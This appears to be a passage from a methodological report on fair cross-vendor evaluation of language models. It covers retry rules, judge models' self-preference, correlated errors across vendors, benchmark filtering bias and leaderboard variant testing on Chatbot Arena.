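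Under equal conditions, DeepSeek comes last in both columns. But its rate with retries is lower than the other two models' rates without them, so an evaluator who allowed retries only for DeepSeek would have ranked it first.

Some of this improvement may come from fewer false alarms rather than from retries, because the same prompt included an instruction to write full `std` paths, which the checker accepts. The models also judged the names they had written, so they could repeat any mistake they failed to notice.

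Discarding invalid outputs without replacing them is even riskier. Suppose Model X gives readable answers to 95 of 100 questions and gets 76 right, while Model Y gives only 70 readable answers and gets 63 right. Discarding the unreadable answers gives Y the higher score, 90% to 80%, even though X answered more questions correctly. The calculation for retries assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of being readable, and that Y would do as well on the questions where its first answer was unreadable.

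| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs count as failures | 76% | 63% |
| Invalid outputs left out | 80% | 90% |
| Up to three retries, then failure | 80% | 89% |
| Average calls per question with retries | 1.05 | 1.42 |

If Y's unreadable outputs came mostly from hard questions, leaving them out would have removed the hardest part of Y's test. Retries at least make Y attempt those questions, but it then needs about 35% more calls than X. Models with the same retry limit can therefore use different numbers of retries, so the evaluator should report the number of calls and their cost beside the score.

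The rule for when to retry matters as much as the limit on retries. If the evaluator reruns a model whenever its answer is wrong, a model that is right half the time has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four independent attempts. That is fair only if the user will also be able to recognise wrong answers, for example by running tests on a program. Rerunning a model after it says "I don't know" is worse, because it pushes a cautious model into guessing.

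The following rules keep retries from favouring one vendor.

| Output | Retry? | How to score what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Server or network fault | Yes, for every model, with a separate limit | Report as missing and show its effect on the ranking |
| Reply cut off by the evaluator's token limit | Raise the limit for all models and rerun them | Failure |
| Unreadable format | Only if the product would retry, with the same limit and message for all | Failure, counted apart from false answers |
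| "I don't know" | No | Abstention |
| Refusal by a safety filter | No, unless the product has a fallback | Its own category |
| Invented package or claim | Only if the product has the same checker | False content |

The evaluator should set the rules before seeing any results and publish both the first-attempt score and the final score. Buyers whose software makes only one call can then use the first-attempt score, and those whose software retries can see how much of the final score depends on retrying.

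## Whether judge models favour their own vendor

Evaluators can check a registry to see whether a software package exists, but they have no similar reference for whether medical advice is useful or a summary reads well. For these tasks, they often use a judge model to score the answers or pick the better of two. Sometimes the judge ranks a candidate from its own vendor first, which may be because it is biased towards that vendor's models or because their answers are better.

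Researchers use the term "self-preference" for the extra credit a judge model gives its own answers. Same-family preference also covers answers from related models, as when one GPT model grades another.

### Why raw scores are not enough

*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI assistants serve their users, had several models judge pairs of answers. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 won 75.8% to 83.2% of their comparisons with strong models from other vendors. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answers to those of three rivals more than 74% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to mark Claude models down. These figures suggest that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were biased towards their own families and Claude against its own, but win rates alone can't rule out that GPT-5.5, for example, deserved to win 80% of its comparisons.

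Comparing the verdicts of two models that judge their own and each other's answers also doesn't settle whether either favours itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judge both models' answers. Qwen won 52.3% of the comparisons when it was the judge and 50.0% when Llama was. The difference suggests mild self-preference, but three judges from other families gave Qwen 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

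To measure this bias, an evaluator needs an estimate of the scores the answers deserve. This estimate can come from other judge models, from people, or from software when it can check the answers, and each source has its own errors.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used two sizes of model from each of four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge graded its own outputs. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared outputs from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements.

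They first calculated each judge's support for each family, which is the share of the family's comparisons that it won, counting a tie as half a win. Every comparison is worth one point in total, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

The obvious test of bias subtracts a judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own. Since the four figures add up to 2, this gives:

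naive score = own support − (2 − own support) / 3 = 4/3 × (own support − 0.5)

The naive score depends only on how often a family wins with its own judge, so a strong family will always seem to have a biased judge. Qwen's judge gave Qwen a win rate of 0.620, for a naive score of 4/3 × (0.620 − 0.5) = 0.160. Yi's judge gave Yi a win rate of 0.497, for a naive score of −0.004. These scores make Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. Across the four families, the naive score had a correlation of 0.95 with the overall strength of the answers.

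Awuni and colleagues corrected this by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge:

lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

Both terms include the strength of the family's answers, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The difference is an interaction between models and judges, like the one between models and prompt templates.

| Family | Its own judge | Other three judges | Lift | Naive score |
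|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift. Yi's judge gave Yi slightly less than half the points, but the other judges gave it far fewer. The average lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

Part of each lift comes from the rival judges. Suppose every judge adds 6 points to its own family's share whenever that family takes part. Qwen then gains 6 points from its own judge. Each rival judge takes 6 points from Qwen in one of Qwen's three match-ups, or 2 points on average, so the lift is 8 points rather than 6. By the same ratio, Qwen's lift of 7.6 points corresponds to about 5.7 points of extra credit.

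The lift also measures quality by the other judges' verdicts, so it would be the same if the verdicts of Yi's judge reflected real merits in Yi's answers that the others' did not. Awuni and colleagues had three annotators label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one annotator under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. On the pairs they could match to all four judges' verdicts, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.45, or 1.47 when they added the human verdict to the calculation.

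The lift would have shrunk if better answers explained it, but it did not. This is useful evidence against that explanation, though not conclusive, because the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs and labels this noisy can miss real differences in quality.

A more likely explanation is familiarity. The judges predicted their own family's answers much more easily, giving each token an average probability of about 50%, against 25% for other families' answers. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect on the odds fell from 1.35 to 1.12 in the full set of judgements. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference. A judge might both predict a text easily and rate it highly because the text matches what it was trained to treat as good.

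### Verdicts that depend on the order

In the same study, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Indecision alone cannot make a judge's two verdicts differ more than 50% of the time. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* each time, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q* will name different winners when the answers are swapped with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to picking the first answer 88% of the time.

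Awuni and colleagues counted reversed verdicts as ties, which removes the advantage of coming first but also discards any same-family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 0.211, about three times as large. This shows that unstable verdicts can hide bias, but 0.211 isn't a better estimate, because the steadier judges contribute more of those pairs.

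Newer and larger judges are less affected by the order of answers. When *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) swapped the order in seven languages, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.8% and GPT-5 83.2%, while Qwen2.5 7B kept only 31.1%. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer, so order effects don't always favour the first.

### Using people as the reference

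Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 outputs by having nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each output on qualities such as completeness and logical correctness, and the nine models rated the same outputs. The researchers then fitted this regression:

judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

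The baseline accounts for how lenient or strict each judge is. The slope measures how closely the judge follows the human raters. Self-bias applies only to the judge's own outputs, and family bias applies only to outputs from other models in its family. The full version also includes a constant for each quality rated and an error term.

In one of the study's simulated examples, the slope is 0.8 and self-bias is 0.25. If people score two outputs 0.5 each, the judge scores the other model's output 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

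GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had significant negative self-bias, mainly because it scored its own summaries harshly on faithfulness to their sources. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The leading models' self-bias was small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart.

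This method depends on the human scores. If people overlook part of what makes a strong model's answers better, the regression can count that part as self-bias. Agreement among the raters beyond chance was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. When the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judge models from a family they had left out of the comparison, the pattern stayed much the same, which makes errors by the human raters a less likely explanation.

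For each judge and related model, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more the judge preferred the model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for nine of the 12 pairs, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-5 favoured answers from GPT-4, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly underrated its own.

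The human labels affect the result less than they seem to. If every judge's verdicts cover the same comparisons, the human preference appears in both figures and cancels out, leaving a comparison between judges, like Awuni and colleagues' lift.

### When a poor judge looks biased

Chen and colleagues measured a model's bias towards itself as the win rate it gave itself minus the win rate three outside judges gave it. By this measure, small models were far more biased than large ones. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B by 2.1.

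A very small model may be unable to tell good answers from bad. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it picked winners at random, it would give itself 50% and appear to overrate itself by 42 points. In the same way, a poor judge with excellent answers would seem to underrate itself. Favouritism is a safer conclusion when a judge gives its own answers a win rate that is both above 50% and higher than the reference rate.

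The reference is also uncertain. The outside judges agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs, so the difference between their win rates and the human ones has a margin of error of about ten points. A measured self-preference of two or three points is therefore too small to interpret.

### Judges released in 2026

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer judges. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random. The lift here is a model's average rank from the other seven judges minus the average rank it gave itself. The ranks in the table are derived from the study's published averages and win rates.

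| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the other seven | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so most of that win rate reflects better answers. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers slightly below average, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them close to the top.

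Poor judging cannot explain the first six rows. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5, and all six judges ranked their own answers better than that. Poor judging could explain the two Qwen results. If Qwen3.8 27B ranked the answers at random for one question in eight and agreed with the other judges on the rest, its lift would be about the same as in the table.

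GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It was presumably even stricter with the competing answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' baseline term addresses such differences in strictness between judges.

In simulated consultations with patients, the average lift was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that the judges disagree in ways that favour their own vendors, but it does not show which judge is right about GPT-5.6 Sol.

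Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result with a test that excluded the models' own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores, but the average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

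This is consistent with the idea that judges respond to familiar writing, since there was none here. But judges varied widely around the average. Before any adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored its own sets 0.86 points higher than the others, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Choosing story elements is also very different from what most evaluators ask models to do.

Tasks with checkable outcomes give a firmer reference. According to Awuni and colleagues, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks and found that some apparent self-preference arises because the judge's own answers are better. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) applied the idea to customer-service agents, testing 25 set-ups of 14 models from six vendors. Software can largely check whether these agents did what the customer needed.

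On a 7-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. This calculation cancels out the quality of the agents and the general strictness of the judges, but it can't show whether Opus overrated the Claude agents or GPT-5.5 underrated them.

Despite the bias, Opus 4.8's overall ranking of the agents was close to their ranking by actual success, with a Spearman's rho of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, Opus ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs further apart. Because the rates in these pairs are so close, some of the apparent mistakes may come from errors in the measured success rates rather than from the judging.

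Not every recent study finds a bias. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models for risks to children, used leading models to judge answers, including their own. The judges showed no strong tendency to pass their own family's answers more often.

The evidence supports a real same-family preference in many judges, including recent ones, when they rate open-ended writing. Its size depends on the judge and the task, and the judge's vendor does not predict it well. Claude Opus 4.7 marked Claude models down in *UXBench*, while Claude Opus 5 favoured its own medical answers. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as a judge.

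### Answer keys and human samples

The most effective remedy is to give the judge less to decide. A judge that only matches a short answer to a key has little opportunity to favour its own vendor, and a program that checks a database or runs a test has none. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges' preference for models from their own family averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness but 1.7 for safety, where human annotators rated most pairs as ties.

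Most open-ended work has no answer key, and a list of criteria is a weak substitute. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured their own vendor by an average of 1.22 places when they scored five criteria before ranking, and by 1.26 when they had no criteria. They also cite a study that found self-preference even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

Where no answer key exists, people can grade a sample of the answers. The evaluator compares their scores with the judge's to estimate how many extra points the judge gives its own model family, then subtracts that amount from the judge's scores for the remaining answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend sampling separately for each quality rated and for answers from inside and outside the judge's family, because the bias differs across these groups.

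The sample has to be fairly large. If the judge and the human graders disagree on 30% of pairs, the 95% margin on the judge's extra preference is about 5.4 points with 400 graded pairs from the judge's family, roughly the size of the smaller effects that Mikhailov and colleagues found. With 1,000 pairs it is 3.4 points. The correction applies only to the judge, task and candidates that the evaluator sampled, so a new version of the judge needs a new sample.

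Human ratings can be wrong in ways that a larger sample would not fix. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, three people rated 150 customer-service conversations. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed to do what the customer needed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. Correcting a judge to match these ratings would have made it agree with people about how the conversation felt, but would not have helped the evaluator determine whether the agent had done its job.

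### Excluding related judges

An evaluator can also bar judges from grading their own family. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth when all eight judges counted, with an average rank of 4.3 against 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. When models' rankings of their own answers were excluded, Sonnet moved ahead of Sol, with an average rank of 4.5 against 4.7. GPT-5.6 Terra's rankings of Sol still counted, so barring the whole family might change the result further.

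Excluding judges from grading their own vendor's models can make the comparison unfair if different judges then grade different candidates. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 did. If GPT-5.5 graded only the Claude agents and Opus graded only the GPT agents, the GPT agents would gain about 0.8 points from the more lenient judge. The evaluator would have to adjust for each judge's strictness or have the same outside judge grade every agent.

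A judge model from an outside vendor may also be biased towards particular models. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write and grade image captions, then adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality. DeepSeek-VL2 favoured GPT-4o's captions as well as its own, and InternVL2.5 favoured those of LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision. A rule based on vendors' names would have missed the preferences for other developers' models.

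### Mixed panels

Averaging across judges from several vendors dilutes each judge's bias. It cancels the biases only if every candidate has a related judge and all the judges are equally biased, and neither condition usually holds. On Ansari and colleagues' panel, GPT-5.6 Sol's judge improved Sol's average rank by 0.37 places (2.94 / 8), while Qwen3.8 27B's judge improved Qwen's by only 0.04.

A vendor with no judge on the panel is at a disadvantage. Suppose a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model grade a contest that includes a Mistral model, and each judge adds 6 points to its own family's share. In every comparison with one of those families, the Mistral model's average share across the three judges falls by 2 points, because one judge is from its opponent's family.

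Panels also keep any error that their members share. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study disagreed with people, another of the five also disagreed with them 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five agreed with people slightly less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone, and a vote of all 12 judges did worse still. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four judges and got 27 of 87 close pairs wrong, the same number as with the best single judge. Using judges from different vendors may not help much, since Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges from the same family agreed with each other hardly more than unrelated judges did.

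One error the judges share is a preference for length. Ten of the 12 picked the longer answer more often than people did. A panel of such judges will favour a vendor whose models write long answers, even if none of the judges favours models from its own family.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its ranking is right.

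A panel can still be worth its cost, because it keeps the evaluator from relying on a single judge as partial as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the judges' disagreements show which results depend on the judge. When Bodhwani and colleagues declined to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than the noise in the judging, the error rate on the remaining close pairs fell to 14.8%.

### Swapped order, hidden names and rewritten answers

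Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and removes the advantage of a fixed position. It doesn't correct for same-family preference, which Awuni and colleagues measured after making this correction. Trying every order is impractical with eight answers in one list, so Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers and adjusted for position. The adjustment didn't change the average lift. Evaluators should also report how often swapping the order reverses the verdict, because a judge that reverses half its verdicts provides little information about close pairs.

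Hiding the models' names is easy but does little to reduce this bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, the average lift fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Explicit labels had a larger effect in Chae and colleagues' study, where judges scored a set about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. The two results may differ because a judge doesn't always recognise its own product name, but either way there is no reason to leave labels in.

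If judges favour familiar writing, rewriting all the answers in one style should reduce their bias. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 do this, the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated itself by 7.2 points, down from 18.7. Rewriting can introduce or correct errors. It also removes differences in style that a buyer may care about, so an evaluator choosing a model to write to customers would partly be grading DeepSeek's prose.

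## What testing several vendors' models does and does not show

Studies that cover only one vendor's models often list this as a weakness and propose adding other vendors. Adding them helps because an effect that appears in models from Alibaba, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is less likely to come from something one of these companies did in training.

A result from a single model can still be useful. In *Representation Matters*, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) gave Alibaba's qwen3.6-plus 107 functions from C and C++ programs, presented in ten ways, and asked whether each contained a particular kind of security flaw. About half did, so the model's 53.5% accuracy with the raw source code was barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 83.2% with an outline of each function's syntax and of how its values and conditions depend on one another.

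That gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. This one counterexample disproves the assumption that raw source code is always the best input. But the result doesn't show that other vendors' models would gain as much, since a model that already reads raw code well has less room to improve. It also doesn't show which outline is best, because the runner-up scored 80.4%, a difference of about three functions.

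### How long a ranking stays useful

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (March 2026), objects to ranking particular models. By the time a paper appears, newer models have usually replaced the ones it tested, and an old model's lead is weak evidence of how its successor will rank. Reiter still recommends testing several models, but mainly to find out what they have in common.

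Reiter's example is a trial in which members of the public used a language model to work out what was wrong in invented medical cases. Participants identified a relevant condition 42% to 54% of the time with GPT-4o, 39% to 50% with Llama 3 and 34% to 40% with Command R+. A control group without a language model did so 55% to 67% of the time. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the case directly, so they had enough medical knowledge but communicated poorly with users.

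| Result | For someone choosing a model now | For Reiter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o did better than Command R+ | Useful until either model is replaced | Not interesting |
| No model helped users as much as their usual methods | A reason not to buy any of them yet | Interesting |
| All three did better without a user in between | A guide to what the product must fix | Very interesting |

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company choosing between current models needs the first row, and it can rerun the test when the models change. A research paper that takes a year to appear should concentrate on the other two rows.

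Reiter applies the same argument to prompts, so the 83.2% for qwen3.6-plus will also become outdated. The reason for that result may stay relevant longer. On one safe function, the model was right with all six inputs that left out the source code and wrong with all four that included it. When Stoltman and colleagues combined the code with an outline, the model focused on an unrelated calculation elsewhere in the file. If other vendors' models made the same mistake, that would be the kind of finding Reiter values most.

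### Why three vendors are not three independent samples

A shared failure points to a limit of the technology only if the models did not all learn it from the same source. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that leading models share text from the public web, similar training on human feedback and the same basic architecture. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), vendors also train on the outputs of the same models, build on the same base models and use the same benchmarks.

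Suppose an accident of training would produce some effect in 30% of models. Three independent models would all show it 2.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, that figure would rise to about 15%, under a standard statistical model of correlated events. Testing three vendors' models would still reduce the risk of a false generalisation, but by far less than if the models were independent.

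Spiro measured the correlation between the errors of three vendors' models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77.

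When someone averages the estimates of *n* equally reliable models whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the models are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.77, three models are equivalent to 3 / 2.54 = 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.3. Correlations are lower on some tasks. Five models that classified software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), and nine judge models were equivalent to about 2.2 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

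Spiro's error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have errors of +0.5 whenever the answer is "no" and −0.5 whenever it is "yes". Their errors correlate perfectly even if neither has learned anything from the other. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and may not be comparable. The three models did share a clear bias, overestimating the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

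*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In HELM's MMLU results for 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this agreement.

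In one regression, two models from the same vendor agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Choosing the best model from each vendor can therefore produce a panel whose errors are unusually similar. On a leaderboard of 349 open-weight models, however, sharing a vendor added 6.6 points to the rate of agreement, while the same difference in accuracy added only about 5. Adding vendors therefore brings more variety in some groups of models than in others.

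Models from different vendors can also make very similar errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma model than those of a smaller Qwen model. An evaluator who wants varied models should measure how often their errors coincide, and repeat the measurement after a model is updated.

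Majority votes keep errors that the models share, as they do on panels of judge models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, which probably lowered its score.

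These correlations matter little if an evaluator only wants to describe what today's leading models do, because few vendors make them and the evaluator can test nearly all of them. The correlations become a problem when the evaluator generalises to untested models, including next year's. In that case, adding an older model, a small one or one trained on different data may be more informative than adding a model from a fourth leading vendor.

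### Questions written by one vendor's model

Testing models from several vendors does not stop a test from favouring the model that wrote it, as Xu and colleagues found with translation. When an independent metric did the grading, each model ranked higher on texts it had written than on texts written by the others, by 0.24 places for GPT-4.1, 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4. When the models also did the grading, these advantages grew to 0.29, 0.26 and 0.55 places.

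A model's advantage from writing and grading the test depended heavily on the language of the texts. For translation from Bemba, a language of Zambia, into English, the advantage was 0.62 places for Claude and 0.59 for Gemini. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model's advantage exceeded 0.15. The models write varied English, but their texts in the less familiar languages were repetitive, each model in its own way. In these languages, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and Gemini translated those texts better than its rivals did.

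The advantage from the texts alone was smaller with the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts than with the 50 least varied. It fell from 0.30 to 0.20 places for GPT-4.1 and from 0.24 to 0.17 for Gemini, and it disappeared for Claude. The three models also agreed on how to rank Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, which differed more in quality. A test written by one vendor's model is therefore riskiest when that vendor's model is a close contender and the language is one that models write poorly. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models tend to do better on benchmarks they generated themselves.

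### Questions kept because a model failed them

Using a model to filter a benchmark's questions can bias the benchmark against that model. Suppose four models try each candidate question, and the benchmark keeps it only if fewer than two get it right. When exactly one of the other three is right, the question is dropped if Model A answers it correctly and kept if A doesn't. A's vote can therefore lower A's score on the benchmark but never raise it.

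Li measured this penalty by replaying saved results with randomly chosen panels. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, a model on an eight-model panel scored 4.1 points lower than it did with an outside model in its place. On MMLU the penalty was 6.5 points. Larger panels reduced it to 0.4 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.0 point with 64 models on MMLU. The penalty fell to 1.2 points when an eight-model panel voted using its answers to one BigCodeBench prompt format and Li scored its members on their answers to another.

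Related models that had no vote lost less, about 0.7 points when models from their line made up half of an eight-model panel. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had warned that filtering can be unfair to a model built on the same base model as the filter.

MMLU-Pro's developers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of those eight models came from the Llama 2 line. Li scored 154 models on the original MMLU questions that remained and found 36 pairs whose order had clearly reversed. In every pair, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. The developers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the filter may not be the only cause. Li found no clear reversals on the filtered version of BigCodeBench.

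### The mix of languages and topics

A question set can favour one vendor even if every question in it is fair. Suppose Model A scores 80% in English and 60% in Korean, while Model B scores 76% and 70%. A leads by 2.6 points if 90% of the questions are in English, and B leads by 3 points if half are. The two models tie when about 71% of the questions are in English.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how the mix of prompts affects model rankings. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Changing the mix of languages moved models by up to 15 places out of 55, and changing the mix of prompt types moved them by up to 14. These are maximums, because the researchers looked for the mix that helped each model most. Models ranked just below a cluster of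 models with similar scores moved most easily. The site's main text leaderboard now has over five million votes, so shifting it would take many more prompts.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight, which stops a large group from dominating the ranking. But equal weighting is also a choice, and a company whose customers write mostly in English should weight the results by its own traffic. A public leaderboard can publish separate scores for each group so that readers can apply their own weights.

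### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Vendors can also choose which of their models enter a comparison. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 that differed from the released one ranked highly on Chatbot Arena. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. They counted ten from Google and none from academic labs. A vendor could release the variant that scored best and keep the other scores private. The paper discloses that some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

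Choosing the best of many variants can raise a score through luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but such noise is why entering more variants tends to raise the best score. With margins of about 21 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

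The organisers put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. They were right that new votes remove the effect of luck. They also objected that the much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The paper's figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

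When variants really differ, new votes do not remove the advantage of picking the best one. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The organisers consider it a benefit that testing helps vendors find their best model, and users do benefit if their tastes match the voters'. But a vendor with 27 attempts has an advantage over one with a single attempt, much as an evaluator can favour a model by trying more prompts on it. The organisers replied that any vendor may test variants and that they had tested nine for Cohere that year, but vendors with the same permission can still make different numbers of attempts.

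The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on this data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The organisers pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters, so the experiment cannot show how much a model would gain on the site itself.

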